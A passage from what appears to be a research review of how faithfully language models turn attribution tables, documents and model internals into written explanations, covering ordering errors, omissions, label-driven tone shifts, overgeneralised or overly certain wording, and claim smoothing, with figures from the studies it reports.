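| GPT-4o mini | 28.8% | 27.5% | 13.8% |
| *He and Martens* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
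| GPT-5 | 2.0% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 7.2% | 23.0% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 30.7% | 15.4% |

Rank errors remain the more common kind for GPT-5 and both Claude models even after their count is halved, but not for GPT-4.1. The correction also leaves the comparison between GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 largely unchanged, because it halves the rank errors of both.

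In He and Martens' study, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the only model with fewer wrong ranks than wrong directions. However, each model in that comparison was the extractor for its own drafts, and DeepSeek was the best extractor. When the other four models checked DeepSeek's narratives, they found 5.5% to 8.5% of ranks wrong and 2.5% to 4.7% of directions wrong. With the rank error rates halved, the two kinds of mistake are about equally common.

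Newer models are not clearly better at getting the order right either. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 88% to 91% of ranks and 98% to 99% of signs right on genuine tables. With a similar prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 89.5% of ranks and 98.3% of signs right. The datasets and extractors differed, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Neither model is among today's strongest.

These figures also don't measure how much harm the remaining ordering mistakes do. Neither study reports how far apart the swapped attributions were, so some mistakes may swap nearly equal attributions and hardly mislead anyone. A reversed direction can also be trivial if the attribution is close to zero.

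The order of features becomes much harder to preserve as explanations get longer. He and Martens had an older DeepSeek model write about eight features instead of four, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the extractor both times. Sign accuracy stayed at about 96%, but rank accuracy fell from about 90% to 75%. A feature's sign has only two possible values however many features there are, but moving one feature from first to last in a list of eight puts all eight in the wrong position.

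## What is left out and what comes first

Most of the narratives described so far covered three or four inputs that code had already chosen. Real evidence often includes many more. If a bank gives a language model a table of fifty inputs and asks for a short letter, the model has to decide which ones to mention. When the prompt gives no rule for this, the choice depends on what the model learned in training about what usually matters.

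### What language models keep when space runs out

Asking a model for shorter and shorter summaries of a document is one way to find out what it treats as important. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, asked 13 language models to summarise the same documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. They assumed that a model drops the least important content first, so the content that remains in the ten-word summary has the highest priority. The documents were abstracts of clinical trials, sections of research papers in computational linguistics and astrophysics, and transcripts of meetings.

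To track the content, the researchers had GPT-4o write questions that most documents of a given type answer, such as which condition a trial treated. Merging duplicates left 10 to 21 questions per document type. A second model answered every question from the full document and split each answer into single claims. A question's score is the share of those claims that a summary supports. If the full answer contains four claims and the ten-word summary supports one, the score is 0.25.

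For the trial abstracts, the focus of the study and the condition treated scored well even in ten-word summaries. The study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. Even uncommon topics could be included. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts regularly mentioned them.

Each model was fairly consistent in which claims it chose when it summarised the same document five times. Agreement was about 0.80 for the trials and 0.75 for the other documents, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Different models also made broadly similar choices.

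The language models agreed much less with people. The researchers asked both the models and 18 experts, including physicians for the trials, to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Experts with each other, meetings | 0.60 |
| Experts with each other, clinical trials | 0.46 |
| Experts with each other, computational linguistics | 0.26 |
| Experts with each other, astrophysics | 0.16 |
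| Models' summaries with experts | 0.24 |
| Randomly selected text with experts | 0.22 |
| Models' ratings with experts | 0.32 |
| Models' ratings with their own summaries | 0.33 |

On average, the summaries matched the experts' priorities barely better than randomly selected text did, although the best model reached 0.35. This is partly because the experts disagreed with one another, especially in astrophysics, but the match was also weak for meetings and trials, where they agreed more. The experts only rated questions, and might have chosen differently if they had written summaries themselves.

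The last row matters for anyone who wants to check a model's priorities by asking about them. In one example, three physicians each gave a trial's significant statistical results the top rating of 5. The language model rated these results 4, but in its summaries it gave them a prominence equivalent to only 2.5 on the same scale. A bank that asked its language model which inputs deserve the most attention could therefore get a sensible answer and still receive letters that stress something else.

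Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, counted words instead of claims. Seven models summarised 3,919 news articles, chat conversations and French call-centre dialogues at ten lengths, from 10 to 100 words. The researchers scored each word's importance as the share of the ten summaries that contained it. About half of the scored words appeared in only one of the ten summaries, while 6% to 8% appeared in at least eight. In the news articles, names and central events scored highest.

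The models' choices were more like one another than like those of older methods, such as taking the opening words or counting how often each word occurs. Human summaries fell in between. Models from the same family were more alike than models of the same size, whereas Trienes and colleagues found no consistent family resemblance. The findings may differ because one study compared words and the other compared claims. Two models that make the same claim in different words agree only when claims are compared. Related models probably use similar wording, which would make them seem more alike when words are compared.

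Zhou and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to predict each word's importance from an open model's internal activations as it processed the document. The predictions were best from the middle and later layers. On a ranking score with a maximum of 1, they scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than those of probes trained on copies of the models with random weights.

This suggests that the model has partly settled what to include before it writes the first word. It may contain something like the content plan of older data-to-text systems, though one that is harder to read than the output of a separate module. The evidence so far is only a correlation. To show that these activations control the selection, researchers would have to change them and see whether the summary changed too, which Zhou and colleagues propose as a next step.

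None of this work used tables of attributions, and the models are much weaker than today's best. It does show that a language model asked to pick out what matters will choose consistently, and that consistency can make its selection look better founded than it is. A letter explaining a loan decision would probably focus on income and credit history, whatever the attributions were.

### The effect of input order

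An item's position in the prompt can also affect how prominently a model presents it. Zhou and colleagues found that language models moderately favour words near the start of a document, especially in news. But journalists usually put the most important facts first, so a summary that favours the opening of a news article may be emphasising the right material. To separate the effect of position from that of importance, researchers have to test the same material in different positions.

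In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) tested how the order of articles affects summaries, using 120 news articles about abortion. Ma grouped them into 40 sets of three articles of similar length, with one supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders, producing 240 summaries. Ma prompted the model to write a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that represented all sides fairly.

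Ma then compared each summary with its three source articles using BERTScore, which pairs each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other. The table shows how much higher an article's similarity score was when it came first.

| Article's stance | First compared with second | First compared with third | Variation explained by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion rights | +0.038 | +0.028 | 7.2% |
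| Neutral | +0.027 | +0.028 | 7.1% |
| Opposes abortion rights | +0.024 | +0.021 | 3.8% |

All six differences were statistically significant, but second and third place did not differ significantly from each other. Only the first article therefore had an advantage.

Two other measures showed no significant effect. ROUGE-L measures shared sequences of words, and SummaC estimates whether an article supports the statements in the summary. Ma attributes this to Gemini adopting the vocabulary and framing of the first article without copying its sentences. That is plausible, but BERTScore can't separate a borrowed framing from a larger share of the content, and a difference of 0.03 can't be converted into a number of words or facts. The experiment covered only one model and one topic. It is good evidence that the first article has a small advantage, but it doesn't show that Gemini ignored the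 others.

A table of attributions might be less vulnerable because each row contains a number that indicates its importance, but a bank would be unwise to rely on that. Suppose its software exports the five inputs from the invented loan case in alphabetical order. Housing, which changed the estimate by only 1 point, comes first, ahead of loan length at 20 points. If the model gives the first row a little extra prominence, it overemphasizes the least important input. Database column order rarely changes, so housing would get the same extra prominence in every letter, and the error would not average out across applicants as a random one would.

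Researchers who study narratives often sort the table by size before the language model sees it. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes their results harder to interpret, because a model can get every rank right by following the order of the rows, without comparing any numbers. High rank accuracy on sorted tables therefore doesn't show that the model would find the main factor in an unsorted one.

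The same doubt applies to the 2024 experiment in which language models readily followed a reversed order of importance but often did not follow reversed signs. If the researchers sorted the altered tables too, the models may have followed the new order only because the rows came in that order. Researchers could easily test this by shuffling the rows, leaving the attributions unchanged, and checking whether the order of mention followed the rows or the numbers.

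### What else gets into the letter

Language models can put three inputs in the wrong order even when they receive them as a sorted list. Most of the rank errors that Van den Bulck and colleagues found were reorderings of the correct top three. Sometimes an input from outside the top three replaced one of them, but 91% of those cases came from the two small models. So when code chooses the main factors, capable models usually keep them, and their remaining mistakes are mostly about order.

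The prompt included the other inputs in the applicant's profile but gave no attributions for them, so a model could mention them without any information about how much they had counted.

| Writing model | Top three inputs mentioned | Other inputs mentioned | Average tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 99.6% | 14.2% | 0.31 |
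| GPT-4o mini | 97.0% | 4.8% | 0.30 |
| Ministral 14B | 94.3% | 12.7% | 0.29 |

Given the same prompts, Mistral Large mentioned almost six times the share of the other inputs that GPT-4.1 did. An applicant could therefore get a letter about three factors or five, depending on which model the bank used.

The models tended to mention an input outside the top three when its value looked good. Narratives mentioned a law-school applicant's undergraduate grades 45% of the time if they were above the average for accepted applicants, and 25% of the time if they were below it. This makes a rejection easier to read, but it skews which inputs are mentioned. An applicant with good grades learns of a strength that may have counted for very little, while one with poor grades may not learn of a weakness that counted against them. The harm is limited because these inputs have smaller attributions than any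 of the three that the letter should explain.

Non-discrimination disclaimers had a different cause: the race on the applicant's label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law-school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that race and gender had played no role in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 10%.

These disclaimers leave less room for explanation. The law-school data has three inputs outside the top three, and letters with a disclaimer mentioned an average of about 0.3 of these inputs, compared with 0.7 for letters without one. The loss was small for any one applicant, but it fell mainly on non-white applicants. Their letters mentioned 14.7% of the other inputs when the prompt disclosed race and gender, and 28.0% when it did not.

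### How labels change the tone

The tone scores come from a list of positive and negative English words. A letter's score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones, divided by their total. In a letter with 25 such words, replacing one positive word with a negative one lowers the score by 0.08.

GPT-4.1's average tone fell by the same amount when Van den Bulck and colleagues relabelled girls as boys. The difference between real boys and girls was no longer significant once the prompt left out their sex, so the difference came from the label rather than the pupils' records. A single reader would be unlikely to notice a change of one word in 25.

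Age labels had similar effects. GPT-4o mini's average tone for older loan applicants fell from 0.04 to −0.03 when the prompt presented them as 25 years old. Mistral Large's tone for younger students fell from 0.42 to 0.29 when the prompt disclosed their age and other protected attributes.

Some changes in tone come from changes in which facts the model includes. When the researchers relabelled healthy students as having bad health, GPT-4o mini's average tone score fell from 0.44 to 0.38, mainly because the model added a negative fact, not because it described the same facts more negatively. Nearly all of the fall came from narratives that mentioned health, where the score dropped from 0.50 to 0.39. In the others, it fell only from 0.40 to 0.38.

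Word lists are a crude measure. This one counts "risk" as negative, so loan narratives averaged 0.16 and promotion narratives 0.49, largely because of their subject matter. Comparing narratives within one dataset avoids that problem, but "your savings reduced your risk" and "your savings increased your risk" would still get similar scores despite their opposite meanings.

### When an omission does harm

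A short text has to leave things out, so an omission is not an error in itself. A reasonable test is whether restoring the missing item would change the reader's conclusion. A refused loan applicant needs to work out what mainly caused the refusal, whether the bank had its facts right and whether to challenge the decision. By this test, the writer could omit undergraduate grades that moved an estimate by half a point, because they would change none of these conclusions, but should include a mistyped loan length, which could change all three.

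The test has to be applied to everything the letter omits, taken together. Suppose another applicant's three largest attributions are 9 points for loan length, 7 for savings and 6 for recent credit enquiries. The table also contains five inputs for late payments, on a credit card, a phone contract, rent, electricity and an overdraft, with 4 points each. Leaving out any one of these hardly matters, so each omission passes the test on its own. But a letter that gives only the top three fails because it leaves out all five, which add up to 20 points, and the applicant never learns that late payments did more damage than the length of the loan.

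Omissions also need to be checked separately from inventions. In *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, LeCompte reports that the finance researchers William Grieser, Anthony Cookson and two colleagues examine *omission* and *injection* as two kinds of error in summaries. They used four language models to summarise risk disclosures and earnings calls from large American companies between 2005 and 2024. In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues likewise distinguish missing information from fabricated facts, and warn that omissions can jeopardise medical decisions.

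The school narratives contain a clear injection. GPT-4o mini mentioned health for 28% of students in poor health and 2% of the others. In nearly half of those mentions, it wrote that health affected the outcome although, according to the prompt, the predictor had not used health. Anyone who compared the letter with the prompt would find such a claim, but an omission leaves no sentence in the letter to check.

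Language models that check other models' work have the same difficulty. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. They removed a fact established in the consultation from some notes, and added or altered one in others. They then counted how often a language model judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, where guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of the judge did so in 79% to 94% of cases for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

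The judge did better when told to list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note. With the best such prompt, it flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones. It still missed most of the notes with an omission, partly because a fact removed from one part of a note often still appeared in another.

An attribution table already lists the facts that a letter can mention or omit, one per row. Once an extractor has found the inputs mentioned in the letter, code can compare them with the table. This makes omissions much easier to find than in a clinical note, but deciding which ones matter still takes judgement.

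Language models do not make that judgement reliably without guidance. When Fox and colleagues had two advanced models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models' agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 with written criteria for each grade, but that comparison used a different pair of models and more details, so the criteria may not explain the whole increase.

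Explicit rules have also failed elsewhere. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models score 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures. The models' rankings of the calls had an average correlation of 0.52 across the measures, and 0.85 for sentiment. The lowest correlation, 0.23, was for the measure with the most explicit rule, which was to count the words giving specific information and divide by the length of the text. Language models are often poor at counting words, so this result may be weak evidence about how they grade importance. It is still a reason to test written criteria on more than one model before relying on them.

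Code can check for some omissions when the evidence is numerical. A simple rule, not taken from a published study, is to group related inputs and flag a letter if any omitted group outweighs the smallest factor mentioned. This would catch the missing late payments, which count for 20 points against 6 for enquiries. But in the original loan case, it would pass a letter that left out long employment and housing, the only two factors in the applicant's favour, because they count for 3 points and 1 point, against 5 for enquiries.

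## Strength and certainty of wording

A letter can name the right factors in the right order and still mislead through its wording. In the invented loan case, low savings added 9 points to the applicant's risk. The letter could make that effect sound small by saying low savings "slightly raised" the risk, or large by saying they "greatly raised" it. Wording also conveys how sure the bank is, since "may have raised" sounds less certain than "raised". Researchers have tested how language models handle both kinds of wording, but mostly on material other than attribution tables.

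### How much is "slightly"?

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how Claude Haiku 4.5 turns intensity words into numbers. Tabach told the model that architects should spend more time on innovation, using one of ten words, such as "slightly" or "considerably", to indicate how much more. The model then set the share of the architects' time that innovation would get. Tabach ran each word 30 times.

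"Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" each produced a median of 50%. The five strongest words, from "considerably" to "drastically", produced medians of 60% to 70%. "Moderately" had the lowest median, 45%, perhaps because the model interpreted it as a request for moderation.

The current share given in the prompt often mattered more than the word. When that share was 5% or less, strong words produced a share about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones did. When it was 75%, all ten words produced a median of 80%.

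Tabach tested one small model and did not test people, who may not distinguish "slightly" from "somewhat" either. Tabach also did not test the instruction without an intensity word, so 50% may be the model's usual answer to a request for more.

The experiment turns words into numbers, whereas a model writing a narrative turns numbers into words, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would use "slightly" and "somewhat" interchangeably for attributions of 5 and 9 points. It is more relevant to extractors, which have to work out importance from prose. If an extractor treats the four weakest words as equal, and a letter says that savings "somewhat" raised the risk and enquiries "slightly" raised it, the extractor can use little besides the order of mention to rank the two factors.

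In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how language models put probabilities into words, as they must when writing narratives. They gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as floods, each consisting of 100 estimates of the same probability. The models chose one of seven phrases to describe the probability, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how consistently it used phrases expressing greater likelihood for higher probabilities, with a deduction for phrases it never used.

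GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4's phrases were also close to the meanings experts give them, with an average error of 8 percentage points. A capable model can therefore match words to numbers when it has a fixed list to choose from. But probability phrases have published numerical ranges, which climate scientists use in their reports. "Greatly increased your risk" has no such range, so a model has less to guide it when describing an attribution.

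### Findings that lose their limits

A summary can also make a finding sound broader than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models in 2024 and 2025. The originals were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Coders looked for three features that make a conclusion broader:

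- It describes a whole category of people or things instead of a specific or counted group.
- It uses the present tense instead of the past.
- It recommends an action instead of describing a result.

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective".

The table shows how many texts had at least one of these features, for the 100 medical abstracts and four of the newer models.

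| Text | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The accuracy prompt, an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies, made every model except Claude broaden more conclusions. Overall, it multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90. Utrecht University describes this as "nearly twice as likely", but the figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, and would raise a rate of 50% to about 66%.

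Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made errors more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. Alternatively, the models may not have treated a change of tense as an inaccuracy, although that would explain only why the prompt failed to help, not why it did harm.

For the full articles, the researchers also had summaries that medical experts had written for clinicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the language models' summaries as in the experts'.

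In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that broader wording is not always a mistake. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a scientific paper, and the discussion section often makes much broader claims. Readers also expect a summary to tell them what a result means. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisation is legitimate, and did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. Their figures measure departures from the original wording, so Utrecht University overstates the finding when it calls the conclusions "inaccurate" in up to 73% of cases.

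The objection explains less well why the models differed so much. All four models in the table summarised the same abstracts with the same prompts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to the originals while Llama 3.3 70B did not. If a good summary had to broaden its source, Claude's summaries should have been noticeably worse, but nobody has shown that they were.

Small changes in wording may also matter more to the public than to specialists. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees to rate research conclusions from psychology and medicine. Laypeople rated unqualified present-tense claims, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated such claims higher still. A specialist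 who approves a summary may therefore not realise how broadly other readers will take it, and a language model used to check it may not flag the problem either.

Grawitch's objection is weak when applied to a letter about a single loan. "Your low savings raised your estimated risk" describes one prediction, as the SHAP table does. But one applicant's attributions can't support a claim about borrowers in general, such as "Low savings raise the risk of default."

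### When "may" becomes "is"

Newer models still change how certain a text sounds, even when they only rephrase one sentence. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which.

When the models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. When they rewrote the findings as newspaper reports, they changed it in 44% to 75%. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a radiologist named a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, but Qwen3 8B wrote that the disease was the cause.

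The exact rates depend on judging which sentence sounds more certain, and human raters agreed only weakly about this. GPT-5.4 mini matched their average view better than a typical individual rater did. It also found a change in 23.9% of news reports that people had written about the same findings, but those writers had other aims and sources, so this figure is only roughly comparable with the models' rates.

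When told to preserve certainty, the models raised it about as often as they lowered it, but they still changed it in around 40% of the rewritten sentences. A bank that looked only at the average change would think the problem was solved, while many of its letters would still sound too sure or not sure enough.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology reports repeatedly, the share of sentences it had made more certain grew from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. Systems that revise a narrative over several rounds could have the same problem, although those rounds usually aim to correct errors rather than rephrase everything.

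Reducing randomness does not reliably solve the problem either. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, the least random setting. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased changes in certainty, mostly towards more certain wording. The two groups used different models and measured different things, so a bank would have to test the setting on its own letters.

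### Smoothing over mixed evidence

*Smoothing* means stating a conclusion more firmly or broadly than mixed evidence allows. The invented bank would be smoothing if it wrote "Everything in your application pointed to a high risk", because the applicant's employment and housing had lowered the risk estimate.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, developed a measure of smoothing called SmoothScore. They applied it to systems that search the web, read many documents and write a long report with citations. The measurement has four main stages:

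1. **Extract the claims.** A language model picks out the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, and keeps any hedges and conditions attached to them.
2. **Search for evidence on both sides.** For each claim, one agent looks through every cited document for support. A sceptical agent looks through the same documents for anything that contradicts or limits the claim.
3. **Group the evidence by aspect.** A claim that one method is better than another might have separate aspects for speed and accuracy. Evidence from both searches goes under the aspect it concerns, so that like is compared with like.
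4. **Score the claim.** GPT-5 decides how much the claim would have to change to fit the evidence.

A score of 1 means the claim can stand, and a score of 2 means it needs a caveat. A 3 means an important part of the claim, such as its scope or confidence, has to change. A 4 means the conclusion has to become much narrower or explicitly mixed, and a 5 means it has to be replaced.

One claim that scored 3 concerned three techniques for making large language models cheaper to run. The cited documents showed that each could help in some settings, but none had tested them together. The report still concluded that combining them "ensures" that very large models can run without a matching rise in delays. A reader who checked each technique against its own citation could have found support for all three and missed the overstatement.

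Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on questions from four datasets. The table gives each system's lowest and highest result across the datasets.

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
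| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Even the best systems downplayed something important in about a quarter of their main claims, and the worst did so in nearly all of them.

These figures rely on GPT-5's judgement. On 73 claims that two of the researchers also scored, GPT-5 gave the same score as the first researcher 56% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 58% of the time. But the first researcher gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored that high.

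GPT-5's scores may also overstate the differences between systems. On the same claims, Gemini Deep Research averaged 1.33 points more than Luna in GPT-5's scores, but only 0.75 points more in the first researcher's. Favouritism towards a model from the same developer is unlikely to explain this, because judges from Google and Anthropic produced gaps of 1.50 and 1.54. All of them ranked the systems in the same order, so the order is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

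Part of the cause was that the systems rarely opened the pages they cited. Luna opened 19% of them, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. They mostly worked from short extracts in search results, which often leave out a study's limitations. The researchers therefore had both models write new reports, giving them the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or both.

| What the model received | Luna: claims scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: claims scoring 3 or more |
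|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions helped much more when the model also had the documents. This makes sense, because a model can't report a limitation it wasn't given.

An attribution table is much shorter than a set of research papers, so a model can easily read all of it. But the table may leave out doubts about its numbers.

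### Doubts missing from the table

In the narrative that Pratama and Tseng audited, Phi-2 reversed the direction of three factors, although its prompt did include directions. The prompt listed the four main factors, each with a signed number and a statement of whether it increased or decreased the risk. Age was not among the four, so Phi-2 had no direction to follow for age. The prompt also included no information about how reliable the directions were.

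The evidence was uncertain. Each number averaged scores from SHAP and LIME, which often ranked the factors differently. Changing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted probability of default by nearly 8 percentage points on average. The predicted probabilities also differed from actual default rates by about 12 points on average, so even the 94% risk in the audited case was less certain than it looked.

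Pratama and Tseng put more weight on how often a factor's sign changed between applicants. The more common sign appeared in 79 of 100 cases for borrowing to fund a venture and in 59 for loan size, but income was split almost evenly between the two signs.

That is true of the applicants as a group, but it doesn't make the direction uncertain for any one of them. A model could correctly count income against half the applicants and in favour of the other half, depending on loan size. The audited applicant wanted to borrow a full year's income, so by that account income should have counted against them, yet its score was negative. A lender would have to recalculate the attribution for the same applicant several times to find out whether that sign was reliable.

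The researchers propose checking automatically that every factor in the narrative comes from the prompt, that every direction matches, and that the largest factor appears. The audited narrative fails all three checks. But a narrative that repeated an unreliable sign in confident wording would pass them, with perfect sign accuracy.

A language model can't solve this by hedging. Suppose the invented bank's table gives enquiries an attribution of +5, with no other information. If the model writes "Your recent enquiries may have raised your risk", the "may" is a guess, because the table doesn't show how reliable the 5 is. An applicant might also take it as a sign that the bank has doubts about enquiries in particular.

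Suppose the bank recalculates the attributions 20 times with different random samples. Loan length stays between 19 and 21 points, while housing varies between −3 and +1. If the table includes those ranges, the model can write plainly that loan length raised the risk, and that housing made little difference and may have counted either way. Without the ranges, it has no basis for describing the effect of loan length with more certainty than that of housing.

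Models may describe uncertainty poorly even when they are given it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also asked their nine models to describe how uncertain each prediction was, using seven phrases from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, compared with 0.96 for describing probability, and no model scored above 0.40. The models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving them summary figures instead of leaving them to work from the 100 estimates did not help.

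The test was somewhat harsh because it marked models down for never using "completely uncertain", which would have been a strange description of any of the estimates. Even in the most uncertain predictions, the estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. The researchers had also measured certainty by a simulation setting that only partly determines the spread of the estimates. When they used the spread itself, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. That is still far below its score for probability, so a bank that added ranges to its table would need to check that its letters described certain and uncertain attributions differently.

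## Written explanations of a language model's internal workings

The parts inside a language model have no names, unlike the rows in a bank's table of attributions, which have names such as "loan length" that the applicant already understands. A researcher can calculate that a certain neuron helped to produce an answer, but the calculation doesn't show what that neuron does. Someone has to describe the neuron in words before an explanation can mention its role, and researchers increasingly give that job to another language model. A language model then writes the labels as well as the explanation, so the reader has less to check the explanation against.

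### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows which internal components contributed to a language model's output and how they affected one another. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the graph starts with the words of the question and ends with the candidate answers. The components between them are either single neurons or *features*, patterns of activity that a separate network has learned to pick out. Weighted links show how much each component raised or lowered the activity of others. Researchers who traced this question in several models found similar steps in each, first identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital.

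One graph can contain hundreds of components, so researchers group those with similar functions and name each group. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, cite an estimate that doing this by hand takes one to two hours per graph.

### From neurons to a three-word label

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process in *ADAG*. They tested it mainly by asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, questions about state capitals.

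| Step | Result | What it discards | How the researchers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the answer | Neurons with scores and weighted links | Neurons below 0.5% of the combined score of the top five answers | No new score, as the method comes from earlier work |
| Group the neurons | 64 clusters | Differences between neurons in a cluster | Similarity within clusters, balance of sizes, and how often members have opposite effects |
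| Describe each cluster | The best description of its inputs and the best of its outputs | The strength of its effects compared with other clusters | A simulator's predictions |
| Write a label | One to three words | Most of both descriptions | No score |

A neuron's score is its activity multiplied by how fast the combined score of the five most likely next words changes with that activity. The neuron's score is approximate because it treats the model as linear around this one question and holds fixed how much the model attends to each earlier word.

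The software groups neurons using two lists for each one. The first shows how much each word of the question contributed to the neuron's activity, and the second how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate answer. Neurons count as similar only if both lists match. The researchers chose the number of clusters by hand, and a smaller number could have merged "Texas" into something like "southern states".

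Language models then describe the average lists for each cluster. For the inputs, the model receives example questions with the most influential words highlighted, but no figures. For the outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives whole numbers from −10 to 10, scaled separately for each cluster so that its strongest effect is always 10 or −10. So a cluster that barely affected the answer looks as strong as one that largely determined it. The graph still contains the real strengths, but a narrative based only on the descriptions would have no sound basis for ranking the clusters.

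The researchers use *simulator scoring* to choose between candidate descriptions. A language model, the simulator, receives a description and the example texts and predicts the scores without seeing the real ones. The description's own score is the correlation between the predicted and real scores across all the examples. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real scores, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

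Simulator scoring measures how well a description predicts the pattern of a cluster's effects, but not their strength. Suppose the cluster's real effects on "Austin", "Texas" and "Dallas" are 10, 4 and 0. A description that leads the simulator to predict 5, 2 and 0 gets a perfect score of 1, even though the first two predictions are half the right size.

### Descriptions by a model and by an expert

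For the Dallas question, researchers had already assembled eight clusters by hand. Arora and colleagues gave an expert the same examples they gave the language model, and had the simulator score the descriptions each wrote.

| Cluster | Inputs: expert | Inputs: model | Outputs: expert | Outputs: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| "Say Austin" | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
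| "State" | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Average of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The model did about as well as the expert on inputs and much better on outputs. However, its figures are for the best of 20 descriptions, selected by the same score that the table reports. They fairly represent what a pipeline can produce, since it can always generate 20 candidates, but a typical single description would score lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the output descriptions and also acted as their simulator, and it may interpret its own phrasing more easily than a person's.

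### Switching a cluster off

A more direct test of a label is to change the model. Arora and colleagues set all the neurons in one cluster to zero and looked at the new answer. Before any change, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question.

| Cluster switched off | Likeliest answer | Second likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | Texas (93.4%) | Oklahoma (3.2%) |
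| "Dallas Texas" | Austin (52.7%) | Oklahoma (22.1%) |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin (98.4%) | Texas (1.2%) |
| "Iowa Cedar Rapids" | Austin (96.1%) | Texas (1.8%) |

These results fit the labels. Without the first cluster, the model outputs the right state instead of its capital. Without the second, it loses some of the information about which state the question concerns. The third cluster suppresses southern capitals, so removing it makes Austin slightly more likely. The Iowa cluster has little effect on a question about Texas.

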